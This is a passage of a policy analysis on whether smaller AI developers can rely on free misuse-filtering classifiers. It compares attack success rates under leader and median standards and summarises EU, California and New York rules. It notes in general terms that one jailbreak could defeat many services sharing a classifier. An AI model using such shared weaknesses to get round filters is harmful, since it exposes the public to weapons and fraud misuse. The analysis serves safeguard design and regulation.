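A free classifier may perform much worse than a leading developer's, even if it is the same kind of tool. This is a strong objection to claiming that the smaller developer has matched the leader, but not to requiring it to use the classifier. When a company can't reasonably bring old equipment up to the current standard, the UK's Health and Safety Executive still expects it to consider partial solutions. A filter that stops half of all misuse attempts is a partial solution, and the developer using it should describe it that way.

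A free classifier may do harm if people trust it too much. A company might release a more capable model, or stop reading its logs, because it has installed a classifier. If the classifier halves the chance that each attempt succeeds but the new model attracts three times as many serious attempts, the expected number of successes rises by half. The best protection is to base release decisions on tests of the complete filter, and to treat an untested classifier as removing no risk. Testing then becomes part of the minimum standard, which adds to the cost of using a free classifier.

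Free tools also leave many companies dependent on a few donors. If 50 services run the same classifier with the same settings, one jailbreak may defeat all 50. No donor has to provide updates, and Meta's and Google's main classifiers are already ageing, though a donor can't switch off weights that a developer has already downloaded. A developer can reduce these risks by combining classifiers from different makers, fine-tuning them privately and building software that lets it replace any of them. But classifiers trained on the same public datasets may still share weaknesses that a small company can do little about.

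Finally, a weaker model may need less filtering. The test already allows for this, because a filter on a model that can't help build a weapon removes almost no risk. But the developer has to check the model's abilities again after giving it new tools or further training. Even a weak model can write convincing fraud messages, so a developer that needs no biology filter may still need one for other misuse.

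### The leader's practice or the industry median

A regulator could also avoid the calculation and compare developers with each other. It might expect every developer to match the one with the strongest filters, or only the one whose filters are of median strength. Free tools affect these two standards very differently.

Suppose seven developers face the same test attacks, and four of them have weak filters or none. Then a free classifier that lets through 30% of the attacks becomes available, and every developer with a worse result adopts it. Meanwhile, the leader improves its own filter.

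| Developer | Attacks that succeed before | Attacks that succeed after |
|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | 2% | 0.5% |
| B | 10% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 30% |
| D, the median | 60% | 30% |
| E, F and G | 80% each | 30% each |

The median attack success rate falls from 60% to 30% as soon as the companies install the software. The leader's rate has also fallen, from 2% to 0.5%, so an attack on the median developer is now 60 times as likely to succeed as one on the leader, up from 30 times. A company that has just caught up with the median is therefore better protected than the median company was before, but further behind the leader in relative terms.

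By the time Astroware released open classifiers based on Anthropic's method, Anthropic had moved on to exchange classifiers and linear probes.

The median company's practice is a poor standard on its own. If most companies have no filter, none is required, and if they all install the same weak classifier, that classifier meets the standard. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice. The leading company's practice, on the other hand, may be too strict a standard. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a high standard just because a few companies have adopted it, since they may have gone further than the risk justifies. In AI, the leader may also have a stricter filter because its model is more dangerous.

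A better standard would use the leading developer's filters as evidence of what is technically possible and widely available tools as evidence of what smaller developers can afford. A regulator could start with a minimum that covers both requests and answers, and require test results for each serious risk the model poses. It could then raise the minimum as better tools become free. A company would not meet the standard just by installing the most widely used classifier if its own tests showed that the classifier missed most weapons questions.

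### What current rules require

The European Union's rules come closest to the standard of a leading developer. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include CBRN weapons and large cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, whose safety and security chapter applies only to this small group.

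The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that appropriate measures will often require companies to adopt "at least the state of the art", defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A company can use a less advanced measure only if that measure conclusively rules out the risk. The code lists filtering of inputs and outputs as one example of a safeguard but doesn't prescribe classifiers. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. A provider that relied on a free classifier would therefore have to show how well the classifier withstands attack, and a benchmark score would probably not be enough.

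Smaller firms get help mainly with paperwork. The chapter says that "simplified ways of compliance" should be possible for them, and they may submit less detailed reports. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for support with outside evaluations. But they are not exempt from the requirement for robust safeguards.

The chapter makes some allowance for weaker models. A company can skip outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already met certain conditions. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference, including in its safeguards, may materially increase the risk. A smaller developer whose model has low scores therefore still can't qualify if it has removed a filter that kept the reference model safe. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two, which would be difficult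 with a leading developer's closed model.

The research centre CSET suggests that the chapter may shape expectations outside Europe too. For now, American states ask for less. California's SB 53, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes as a disclosure law, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought it into line with California's law. Both use the same thresholds:

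| Developer | Main duties in both states |
|---|---|
| Trained no model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Trained such a model, yearly revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk |
| Trained such a model, yearly revenue above $500 million | All of the above, and publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk |

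A developer's revenue includes that of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory owned by a large group may count as large. A frontier developer is defined by the computing power it used itself, so a company that only hosts someone else's model appears to fall outside both laws.

California deliberately left smaller companies out of its law. The legislature wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also said that these companies' models could one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Cheaper filters would weaken one argument against extending the law to smaller companies, but extending it would also impose reporting duties that free classifiers would not reduce.

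Neither law sets a minimum performance level for filters, even for the largest developers. California's law requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches "applying mitigations" and incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". That wording is closer to what most leading companies do than to the best that any of them can do.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* asks large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle these matters. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which includes a large developer failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer that promised a specific filter could therefore face a penalty for leaving it out, even though the law doesn't require that filter.

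A developer with users in Illinois should check that state's SB 315 separately, because its thresholds and duties may differ.

The rule against misleading claims matters most to a smaller frontier developer. If it only installed a free classifier and then announced that its filter was as strong as Anthropic's, it could be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Both laws protect statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that had tested the filter and described the results accurately would face much less legal risk.

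Companies below the thresholds may still have duties under other laws. The obligations in New York's act are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". The act creates no right for people to sue over violations, but it doesn't take away their existing rights. Someone harmed with the help of an unfiltered model might argue in an ordinary negligence case that the company could have installed a classifier for very little money. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the court and on what the classifier would have caught.
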